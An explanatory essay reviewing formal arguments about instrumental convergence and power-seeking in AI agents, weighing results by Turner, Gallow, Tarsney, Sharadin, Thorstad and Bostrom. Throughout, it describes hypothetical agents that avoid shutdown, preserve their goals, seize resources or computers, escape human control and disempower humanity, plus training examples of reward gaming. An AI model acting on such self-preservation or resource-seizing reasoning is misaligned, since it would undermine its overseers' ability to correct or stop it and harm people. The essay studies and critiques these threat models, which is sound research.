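In the Bit Universe, a toy example, each region contains bits, which are either 0 or 1. An agent can burn a bit, ruining it for good, to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the east contains 1 and 0, the west contains 0 and 0, and the agent wants only as many 1s as possible in the west. It burns both eastern bits and uses the energy to turn both western bits into 1s. An agent that cares only about the east would burn a western bit to turn the eastern 0 into a 1.

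The two agents burn different things. We can describe both as "burning bits that you don't care about", but this description refers to the agent's goals, so it doesn't pick out a single action that helps them both. "Burning the eastern bits" is a single action, but it helps only agents that care little enough about the east.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to gain resources in such cases. This doesn't follow from their theorems, which don't establish how many agents are indifferent enough to any given region. An agent that wants every region to stay exactly as it is might not be indifferent enough to any of them. Their model also assumes that the agent can find the best possible strategy, which they admit is unrealistic.

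### Rearranging the same rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) make counting possible again in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by sorting goals into finite groups. They use Markov decision processes, in which the world is in one of finitely many states and the agent's actions affect which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

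They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states, rather than drawing a reward function at random. Suppose the four trips have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the trips. Peru gets the 10 in six of them, which makes the left door better, and the right door is better in the other 18. Counting the assignments therefore gives 3/4 again.

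In their terms, something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such group, at least as many arrangements favour it as oppose it. This can be a weak claim. If the rewards were 1, 1, 1 and 0, there would be only four arrangements. The right door would be better in one, and the doors equally good in the other three. Because the left door would never be better, the right door would count as optimal for "most" of them.

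The left door is better only when Peru has a higher reward than each of the other trips. Swapping the rewards for Peru and Norway then makes the right door better. Each arrangement that makes the left door better therefore has its own partner that makes the right door better, so the left door can never be better in more arrangements than the right. Turner and colleagues prove the general result for cases where the options behind one door include a copy of those behind the other, with different states in the same pattern.

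"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses a related theorem to argue that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. The theorem concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, and so care where they end up. Most reward functions favour a large set of possible final states over a single one. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state and can never leave it, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. So for most reward functions, it is better not to die immediately. These reward functions usually have nothing to do with the game's score.

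The theorem doesn't show that agents will avoid every state that could be their last. A robot might pass through the middle of a room on its way to somewhere it prefers to stay. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave that state once it enters.

These results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the approach to other ways of making decisions, including ones that are far from optimal. They still change what a decision-maker aims at and count the results.

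Thorstad criticises this kind of counting with an example called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between these states but never leave the network, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

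Thorstad sees two possible replies, and both weaken the argument from the theorem that artificial agents will be dangerous. If agents would enter Dreamland, we could make them safe by giving them one. If they would instead notice that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them about equally, we can no longer infer much from the number of states. That would also undermine the argument about shutdown, which depended on shutdown being only one state.

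The second reply seems right, and it also applies to Peru's ten hotels. The theorem still holds, but we can use it to draw conclusions about real agents only if its states differ in ways that agents are likely to care about. A living player in Pac-Man can reach thousands of final positions, but many differ only in which dots remain on the screen.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow instead draws the agent's desires from a probability distribution. Every outcome has the same average utility, its utility is equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and the utilities of different outcomes are independent. Gallow usually counts the agent's action as part of the outcome, so two different actions never lead to the same outcome.

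Under these assumptions, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. Suppose the average utility is 0. Then any set of desires is as likely as its opposite, which replaces every utility u with −u and so reverses the agent's preference between the two actions.

But when there are three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose that one action has a certain outcome, while each of two others leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. The expected utility of an uncertain action is an average, so extreme values partly cancel out. If utilities follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is

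σ × √(P(o₁)² + P(o₂)² + ...).

This is σ for the certain action and about 0.71σ for each of the others. The certain action is therefore more likely to be very good or very bad. It has about a 37% chance of being the best of the three, compared with about 32% for each of the others. This bias towards actions that leave less to chance is the first of Gallow's three biases.

The bias is small in this case. Gallow shows that with n actions, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 1/4 for three actions and 1/8 for four, so no action is very unlikely when there are only a few. A bias also needn't make any action likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't choose either.

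Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between tea and coffee, or change its desires so that it will certainly choose tea. If it cares whether its desires change, tea with the old desires and tea with the new ones are different outcomes. Keeping its desires lets it choose between two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If the utilities of all three outcomes come from the same continuous distribution, the agent prefers to keep its desires with probability 2/3. The reasoning is the same as for the trips, so the bias depends on the change leaving the agent with fewer outcomes to choose from by its present standards.

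The last bias is towards having choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day for five days, and the agent can take that day's prize or wait. The first prize has a 1/5 chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Gallow points out that this bias needn't favour survival. In one example, an agent can stay alive for certain, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans start with roulette, so a random agent that can commit to a plan will probably play at least once.

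This strange result depends on treating "safe now" and "safe after one round of roulette" as outcomes with unrelated utilities. Most agents we can easily imagine would value the two almost equally and wouldn't risk death to get the second. If we assumed that similar outcomes had similar utilities, the bias towards roulette could disappear.

Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources, improving one's own thinking or developing technology. Critics have objected that these actions are useful because they put an agent in a better position to act later, and that the results about single choices leave this out. Gallow replies that the results also cover complete plans, since an agent that can commit itself to a plan is making a single choice between plans. The critics answer that comparing two plans at a time is the wrong test, because we want to know how the best plan is likely to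 begin.

A small example shows that the critics are right about this. A machine lights a red or a blue lamp. A beginner who aims for one colour gets it 60% of the time, and a trained operator gets it 90% of the time. Training is free. Suppose that agents care only about the colour and that each is equally likely to prefer red or blue. There are four plans:

| Plan | Chance of red | Chance of blue |
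|---|---|---|
| Stay a beginner and aim for red | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stay a beginner and aim for blue | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Train and aim for red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Train and aim for blue | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If we compare any two of these plans, half of the agents prefer each. Yet every agent's best plan starts with training.

Gallow could reply that agents may also care about whether they train. We can allow for this by treating red with training and red without it as different outcomes, and doing the same for blue. Training is then no longer best for every agent. But if all four utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, an agent still chooses to train about 62% of the time, even though training doesn't give it any more choices.

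This fits Gallow's own theory, because a trained operator's plans leave less to chance. So the disagreement is partly about whether real improvements are like this training. Gallow suspects that an agent that improves its own thinking may leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. But an agent can be confident that its plan will work without being sure which plan it will choose. For example, someone who learns chess can expect to win more often without being able to predict their future moves.

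### Ranking situations by power

Tarsney asks what holds for every distribution that treats all outcomes alike and allows every pattern of preferences except complete indifference. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

The agent moves through a finite decision tree with at least three possible final outcomes. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, so each strategy gives a lottery over final outcomes. The agent can also choose between strategies at random, which makes mixtures of these lotteries available. Its power at any position in the tree depends on how wide a range of lotteries is available from there.

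Tarsney defines four ways to rank positions by power. For each ranking, we can ask whether an agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other (weak convergence), is always more likely to choose it (strict convergence), or chooses it with probability 1 (absolute convergence).

| One position gives more power than another if its lotteries | Strongest convergence |
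|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | Strict |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| would include all of the other's, and more, if we relabelled the outcomes | Weak |
| would extend beyond the other's in every direction if we relabelled the outcomes | Strict |

Relabelling is useful because most real choices close off some options. In the trip example, the right door doesn't lead to Peru, so its lotteries don't include everything behind the left door. If we swap the labels "Peru" and "Norway", the right door's lotteries do include everything behind the left door. The third ranking then applies, and it puts the right door higher.

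The third ranking guarantees only weak convergence, because the extra lotteries may be useless. Suppose the left door gives a 1/2 chance of a trip to Peru, a 1/3 chance of Norway and a 1/6 chance of Japan. Behind the right door, the agent can choose between a lottery with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the same three trips and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The right door offers more lotteries, and one of them matches the left door's if Peru and Norway are swapped. But both lotteries on the right give Norway more probability and Peru less than the left door does, so the agent opens the right door if it prefers Norway to Peru and the left door if it prefers Peru. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to open the right door.

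Tarsney uses the simplest ranking to argue that most agents have a reason to survive. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive can only add to its options. This treats being alive and doing nothing as equivalent to being dead, but an agent that wanted to be dead would not consider them equivalent.

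More generally, an agent might dislike having power or taking the steps to get it. Tarsney accepts that this would rule out absolute convergence, since an agent's dislike of an action can always be strong enough to outweigh the benefits. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to enjoy having power for its own sake as to dislike it. Tarsney therefore expects that agents might still choose more power more often than not, but leaves the question open.

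### When power can't be compared

All four rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking can compare every pair while guaranteeing that random agents are at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one.

Suppose a canteen has ten dishes and serves each customer one at random. A customer can either veto a dish or name a favourite. A veto removes one dish and raises the chance of each of the others from 1/10 to 1/9. Naming a favourite raises the chance of that dish to 3/12 and lowers the chance of each of the others to 1/12.

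| Customer | Value of veto | Value of favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: dislikes one dish (0) and likes the rest (1) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: likes one dish (1) and dislikes the rest (0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An easily pleased customer chooses the veto, while a fussy one chooses the favourite. Even if we treat all ten dishes alike, nearly all customers could be easily pleased or nearly all could be fussy, so we can't tell from these assumptions which choice is more likely. We would need to know whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

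The gaps matter less when an agent can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as being able to bring about any outcome for certain. A customer who was sure to get any dish they ordered would do at least as well as with the veto or the favourite, whatever their tastes. Nearly absolute power is almost as good, since getting the dish they ordered 99% of the time would be worth at least 0.99 to both customers. The fussy customer would gain a lot, while the easily pleased one would gain nothing, because a veto already lets them avoid the only bad dish.

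How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how much it values what it would get otherwise. Suppose a restaurant customer can accept a random dish or take a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, they can order whatever they want, and if it fails, they get their least favourite dish. On a scale from 0 for the least favourite dish to 1 for the favourite, an easily pleased customer might value a random dish at 0.9, and would gamble only if the chance of success were above 0.9. A fussy customer who values a random dish at 0.1 would gamble at any chance above 0.1.

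Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is much more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power than about agents in a world like ours. Agents with that chance will usually find such power tempting unless they can already expect to do very well or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. In our world, even the most powerful people are far from controlling everything, and pursuing power is risky and means giving up things such as a quiet private life.

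Power in this sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any topping anyone suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the topping. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and were less willing to give way.

### Where real goals come from

Even if an action would help achieve most goals drawn at random, real agents might not have goals like these. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of a counting argument: if some space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Turner and colleagues' results could support such an argument about artificial agents, but we often have reasons to expect particular goals.

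Thorstad makes this objection by questioning whether rearranged goals are relevant to an actual agent. Suppose I can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and I value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would give me a reason to rob her. But I act on the values I have, and I couldn't easily have had the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to my options, at −150 and −500, creates many more arrangements that favour a crime, but it makes me no more likely to commit one. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an artificial agent that learned decent values from reasonably good training didn't get them just by luck.

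Suppose a travel company tries to design agents that prefer Peru to the other trips. It succeeds 90% of the time, and when it fails, the agent's preferences are completely random. The probability that an agent opens the right door is then 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements of preferences favour that door.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that counting every arrangement equally ignores that some are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage an agent to seek power in harmful ways. Their theorem doesn't establish this claim about how hard it is to design good goals. Thorstad's examples don't refute it either, since people's values may be a poor guide to the values of a machine that acquires them differently.

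Random goals represent what we should expect when we know nothing about an agent. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of future artificial agents will resemble random draws. The more we know about an agent, the less we need to rely on random goals. For example, we can be confident that almost everyone has a reason to take a free million dollars because we know roughly what people want, such as houses and time off work. We don't have to measure the space of all possible goals to conclude this, but the evidence covers only people.

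## Whether acquiring resources resembles pressing the button

Almost everyone has a reason to take a free million dollars. Bostrom makes the much bolder claim that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a capable enough agent to acquire all the matter, energy and other physical resources it could. Sharadin introduced the magic button before examining this claim, and argues that the claim fails once we say exactly what it takes to promote a goal.

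### Bostrom's thesis and Sharadin's reconstruction

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent can pursue these things without having a special urge to do so. For example, filing a tax return helps people with most of what they want by keeping them out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file tax returns.

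Bostrom wants to use the thesis to predict what an agent will do when we know almost nothing about its final goals. This should work best for very intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help them. Bostrom therefore focuses on superintelligent agents, which are far better than any human at working out how to achieve a goal.

Sharadin reconstructs the argument about resources as follows.

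1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes those goals.
3. So almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

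The argument for pressing the magic button has the same form. Line 1 follows from promotionalism, which Sharadin accepts. Pressing the button promotes a goal of every agent more or less by stipulation, but line 2 is a claim about what resources can do, and it may be false.

Kant and Rawls hoped that shared reasons would lead people to help each other and agree on fair rules. The reason in line 3 is more worrying, because an agent that takes everything leaves nothing for anyone else. Bostrom adds that human beings might threaten such an agent's plans, and that they are made of physical resources it could use. An agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with people while that produced the most decimals, then destroy them once it expected to get more that way.

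### Why more might always be better

Line 2 is plausible partly because resources are exchangeable. An agent can use energy directly, or sell what it can't use and buy something else. Sharadin grants that this makes it seem obvious that one more unit of energy would always help.

Bostrom argues that the value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. With advanced enough technology, an agent could turn almost any matter and energy into whatever it wanted, or into computers, backup systems and defences. A superintelligence could therefore want at least as much as people do, even if it had no rivals and so lacked people's common social reasons for accumulating wealth, such as gaining status, friends or mates.

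Acquiring more resources would also become easier. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself using whatever materials it finds, it can colonise much of the universe by launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could then use distant stars to power computers that work out how to run the planet better, or to build stronger defences around it.

Impatience needn't stop the expansion either. Suppose launching another probe always uses 1 unit of resources and soon brings back 3, and an agent values resources 10% less for each year it must wait. In today's terms, a launch a hundred years from now would use 0.9¹⁰⁰ units and bring back about 3 × 0.9¹⁰⁰. Both amounts are tiny, but the agent would still get back about three times what it used.

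An agent with a very modest goal might still have a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Bostrom's later book makes the same point about an agent that wants ten paperclips, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one of its chapters. Once the agent has apparently made ten, it would still rather become more certain of that than stop.

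Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article from about 2016, includes an example with a button of its own. An agent wants to keep a single ordinary button pressed for as long as possible. It would build a fortress around the button and store energy to repair it, and it could always use one more star to make the fortress a little safer. The article gives a condition that is enough to make an agent use every available joule of energy:

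- For every plan the agent could follow, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility.

Bostrom's claim about unlimited acquisition applies mainly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, not to every agent. For an agent without cheap technology, acquiring more resources may not be worth the investment. If an agent starts late, its competitors may have already taken everything within reach.

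### Extreme resources rather than what?

Sharadin objects that line 2 is incomplete. On the contrastive account, an action promotes a goal only relative to a stated alternative, so we have to ask what the agent would do instead of acquiring extreme resources.

If the alternative is to acquire no resources at all, line 2 is very plausible, since an agent with nothing can achieve hardly anything. But this only gives the agent a reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than none*. According to Sharadin, that reason is dangerous only when the agent has no other options, which should rarely happen.

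Brett, who had to eat either people or poison, has an instrumental reason to eat people rather than poison, almost whatever he wants. Your neighbours have this reason too. Saying only that he has an instrumental reason to eat people sounds alarming, and it can mislead because it leaves out the alternative.

The alternative could instead be to acquire a moderate amount. An agent with a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources could be dangerous, because moderate resources might be all it could take without harming us. But Sharadin says that line 2 is "simply false" on this reading. A million dollars is no better than one dollar for buying a stick of gum right now, and someone who wants to be middle-class is *less* likely to succeed with extreme wealth.

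So line 2 is true under one comparison, but the conclusion is then harmless. Under the comparison that makes the conclusion dangerous, line 2 is false for many goals. Sharadin suggests that we could even prevent agents from ever facing a choice between everything and nothing by giving every agent, artificial or human, a basic income.

A basic income would satisfy the agent that wants gum, but not one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses a similar proposal for artificial agents and points out that if most of an agent's wishes are easy to grant but it also wants to take power from its developers, granting the easy ones leaves it free to concentrate entirely on taking power. The proposal is more promising when the easy wishes are the main source of conflict between the agent and its developers.

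The gum example also does not establish the conclusion Sharadin draws from it. Line 1 requires only that acquiring resources promote *one* of the agent's goals, and someone who wants gum may also want something that costs far more.

### Whether resources bring the world closer to a goal

Sharadin also tests line 2 against the account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If someone with a million dollars gains one more, the world doesn't fit their goal of having a stick of gum any better than before. Likewise, if an agent wants to count sand but has counted none, the world fits that goal no better when the agent owns a thousand bulldozers than when it owns nothing. Sharadin argues that acquiring resources doesn't improve the fit unless the goal itself mentions resources.

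This seems to count against the fit-based account more than against Bostrom. The same problem arose with the person who had to fill a car with petrol to reach the State Fair. Sharadin recognises that resources can make an agent more likely to achieve its goal without improving the fit, and that a defender of Bostrom could count this as promotion too. But Sharadin thinks this reply relies on probabilities again, and so again raises the question of which alternative to compare the action with.

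### Having resources and pursuing them

Gum and a middle-class life are easy or humble goals. Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended, like calculating the decimals of pi, and an agent with such a goal could always use another computer. Sharadin answers that even if *having* extreme resources would help this agent more than having moderate ones, it doesn't follow that *pursuing* them would. Sharadin, for example, would gladly have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones, and it can fail in worse ways.

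Suppose an agent can either settle for one computer, which will certainly calculate a trillion digits of pi, or try to seize every computer on Earth. The attempt has a 0.1 chance of succeeding, in which case the agent would get 1,000 trillion digits. If the attempt fails, people will switch the agent off before it calculates any. The better choice depends on how much the agent values additional digits.

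| What the agent wants (n is the number of digits, in trillions) | Settle for one computer | Try to seize them all |
|---|---|---|
| At least a trillion digits: utility 1 if it gets them, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| As many as possible, all worth the same: utility n | 1 | 100 |
| As many as possible, each worth less than the last: utility n/(n + 1) | 0.5 | about 0.1 |

The agents in the last two rows both have open-ended goals and would both want every computer on Earth, but only the agent that values all digits equally would take the gamble. This supports Sharadin's distinction but reveals a problem with how Sharadin applies it. Sharadin asks whether pursuing extreme resources makes the goal more likely to be satisfied. Pi has infinitely many digits, so an agent that wants them all will never finish, whatever it does, and we need expected utility to compare its options.

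The distinction also matters less as the pursuit becomes less risky for the agent. If the attempt to seize the computers had a 0.99 chance of working, it would be worth about 0.99 to the agent in the last row, nearly twice as much as settling. An agent also may not have to choose between a modest plan and an extreme one. It could secure one computer first and expand only when that was safe. Bostrom's superintelligence is in roughly this position, because it has no serious rivals and can expand with little effort. Sharadin's point applies best to agents that other people can still stop.

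### Whether one goal without a limit is enough

Sharadin accepts that a superintelligent agent with an open-ended goal could be frightening, if acquiring extreme resources promotes such goals. But to extend this conclusion to superintelligent agents in general, we would also need a reason to think that most of them will have open-ended goals. Sharadin sees no reason to think so, and cites Gallow's results about random desires as evidence against it. Sharadin adds that anyone who relies on agents having particular kinds of goals gives up the argument's original attraction, which was that it didn't require knowing what agents want.

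Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to have many complicated preferences, and think that just one without a limit is enough to make an AI prefer to use all the remaining resources in the universe. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an AI's wants with our own. A diver whose air runs out will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile canisters of it. Most people would, however, keep improving the world if they kept finding easy ways to do it. Someone who wants both oxygen and a better world will therefore never be fully satisfied, even with enough oxygen.

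We can see the force of this with some invented numbers. Suppose each of an agent's goals has a 0.1 chance of being open-ended, independently of the others. An agent with one goal then has a 0.1 chance of having an open-ended one. For an agent with twenty goals, the chance is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

So even if open-ended goals are rare, agents that have at least one could be common. This is a good reply to the gum example, and it fits promotionalism, which requires only that an action promote one of the agent's goals.

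But an agent with many goals is also more likely to have one that counts against taking everything. If each goal had a 0.1 chance of being something like "leave the forests alone", an agent with twenty goals would have the same 0.88 chance of having at least one of those. It might then have reasons both to take everything and not to, and its choice would depend on how much each goal mattered to it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with chimpanzees, which many people care about but which are endangered because people also want land and wood. The example shows that a weak concern can lose to stronger wants, but not how strong an AI's concern for us would be.

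### How much a little more certainty is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI would have a use for more resources if it had even one goal it was never certain of having achieved, or one thing it wanted to protect for ever. An AI that wanted only to paint a certain car red could use more energy to make sure that the car was red, and to build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

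Bostrom says the agent with 32 paperclips keeps checking only as long as checking has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility. Suppose its utility is 1 if it has made exactly 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has made a mistake. If each check halves the remaining chance of an uncorrected mistake, the first check raises expected utility by 0.0000005, the second by half that, and so on. The gain never reaches zero, so if checking has no downside, the agent never stops.

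Now suppose that each check lowers the agent's expected utility by a billionth of a unit, perhaps because the equipment might catch fire and melt the paperclips. The agent makes the ninth check, which is worth nearly two billionths, but not the tenth, which is worth slightly less than one. Seizing the planet to build better equipment would be a very bad choice if it had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking someone into destroying the paperclips, since the agent could gain at most a millionth of a unit.

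Checking is also useless if it is too late to fix anything. Someone who wants gum *right now* can't use next year's computers to improve today's chances of buying it. More money might have helped a little, for example if the price had just gone up to $1.05, so Sharadin may be wrong that a dollar and a million dollars give exactly the same chance. But anyone who set out to earn a million first would get the gum too late. The example is a stronger argument against pursuing extreme resources than against having them.

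A goal such as keeping a car red forever has no deadline, so the agent can always find something to improve. It will stop expanding only when it would lose more than it gains from the next improvement. That may never happen if the agent faces no opposition and cares about nothing else.

### Comparing a plan with every alternative

Sharadin compares acquiring extreme resources with one alternative at a time, but we could also compare it with everything else the agent could do. Arbital's article already requires this comparison. If you want to get to San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket works better than doing nothing, but if someone else sells tickets for $400, you will probably buy one of those. Similarly, according to the article, an action that would help with most goals is a convergent strategy only if the best available plan for most goals includes it.

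More precisely, a strategy is convergent if, for most goals, the best plan open to an agent involves it. The article suggests counting the goals that short computer programs of 20 to 1,000 bits could describe, and arbitrarily sets the threshold for "most" at 90%.

This avoids Sharadin's complaint about Brett. If Brett can also have soup, his best plan for most goals won't include eating people or poison. But it matters how we describe X. If X is "acquire some resources", the best plan for buying gum involves X, because the buyer needs a dollar. To conclude that the best plan involves acquiring everything, we still need something like the condition about joules, which compares each plan with one that uses slightly more energy.

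That condition already accounts for the difference between having a resource and pursuing it, because the plan with one more joule must have a higher expected utility after we include the effort and danger of getting the joule. This makes the condition harder to meet. According to the article, an agent wouldn't meet it if its goals needed only limited effort in a limited region and it also wanted to avoid a large impact on the world. The article also says that most goals in a simple programming language probably wouldn't have both features. This is a judgement, since nobody has counted such goals, and someone who measured the space of goals differently might get a different answer.

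Sharadin suggests in a footnote that Elson's account of promotion would undermine Bostrom's argument too, because pursuing extreme resources usually won't be better than everything else an agent could do. But Elson's baseline is so low that even brushing one's teeth usually promotes a goal, so acquiring extreme resources would easily do so too. Line 3 would then be true, but we could infer very little from it about what the agent will do.

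### From useful to pursued

Thorstad grants that power and money are useful for many goals, and questions what follows from this. Bostrom's thesis moves from a claim about what would help agents to a claim about what they are likely to do. Thorstad separates the two and adds a much stronger claim:

- *Goal Realization*: several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
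- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses bank robbery to illustrate the gap between realising goals and pursuing means to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the language of promotionalism, Thorstad has a reason to rob the bank and much stronger reasons not to. Whether a means is worth using therefore also depends on the agent's goals.

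Even agents that pursue something useful may not pursue much of it. Thorstad, like most people, hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people would seriously harm others to become rich, and almost nobody tries to gain total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

Some people who worry about AI make the stronger kinds of claims. *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, compares resources to fuel, which almost all drivers have to stop for sometimes, wherever they are going. The supplement predicts that a superintelligence would try to get resources, avoid competition and escape human control, almost whatever it wanted. The superintelligence would also prefer reliable plans and, other things being equal, fast ones, since less can go wrong in a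 week than in a century. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that "Power, influence, and resources further most AI goals". In its example, an AI that wants to move a ball up a hill would treat people in its way as obstacles, just as it would treat a wall.

Arbital's article is more cautious, describing convergence as a fact about the range of possible agents and not a prediction about what will happen in any particular laboratory. Someone who loves an oak tree won't cut it down for wood, however many other goals the wood would serve. According to the article, though, designers would probably have to make a deliberate effort to build an agent that didn't seek resources.

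The likelihood of catastrophic pursuit therefore depends on which goals artificial agents will have. A common argument is that developers will fail to give agents the goals they intended. Thorstad replies that a small failure wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it needn't want to take over the world. To want that, it would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering humanity, or so much about something else that it outweighed that harm.

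Training has sometimes produced the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys around, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that many such examples involve very simple systems. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

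That answer shows the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do, since, as MIRI points out, an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could also understand morality perfectly and not care about it, though the thesis doesn't imply anything about how likely we are to build one.

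Tarsney describes a way to connect the two debates without claiming that most agents would try to take over. If agents tend to seek power by default, and it is hard to be sure that training has removed this tendency from a new agent before using it, then using a very capable one is risky. This claim is weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because a risk can be serious without being likely. The argument still requires evidence that the tendency is hard to remove, and Tarsney is unsure whether it will be.

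### Resources and the button compared

The magic button and physical resources can both help agents with very different goals, but they differ in several ways that affect whether an agent should pursue them.

| | Pressing the magic button | Acquiring resources |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | None | Effort, and often other resources |
| Delay | Achieves a goal immediately | Helps only after the agent has obtained and used them |
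| Risk | Always works | Can fail or provoke resistance |
| Later choices | None needed | The agent has to use them well |

Ben's attempt to learn the cello illustrates these differences. If he keeps practising after work, he has a 0.4 chance of learning. If someone gave him a million pounds, he could leave his job and practise all day, but his chance would rise only to 0.6 because he might still lose interest or hire a bad teacher. Pressing the button would make him able to play at once.

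Nobody is offering Ben a million pounds, so he would have to start a business. This would take ten years and leave him no time to practise, and it has a 0.2 chance of making him rich. If it did, he would be older and have a 0.5 chance of learning the cello. If it didn't, he would have a 0.2 chance. His overall chance would be

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Having the money would help him achieve his goal, but pursuing it would lower his chances. If someone gave him the money, he would avoid the cost, delay and risk of pursuing it, and only his later choices could go wrong.

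Bostrom's superintelligence would be in a better position than Ben, because cheap spacecraft would reduce the cost of acquiring resources, having no rivals would reduce the risk, and its intelligence would make it less likely to waste what it gained. Some delay would remain, because nothing can travel faster than light. Other stars could help an agent that wants to calculate pi forever, but not one that needs to achieve its goal within days.

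Even if acquiring resources were free, instant and safe, an agent could want not to have them. In Sharadin's example, a person who wants to be middle-class would be worse off with a galaxy and would have to find a way to get rid of it. Pressing the magic button would instead make them middle-class.
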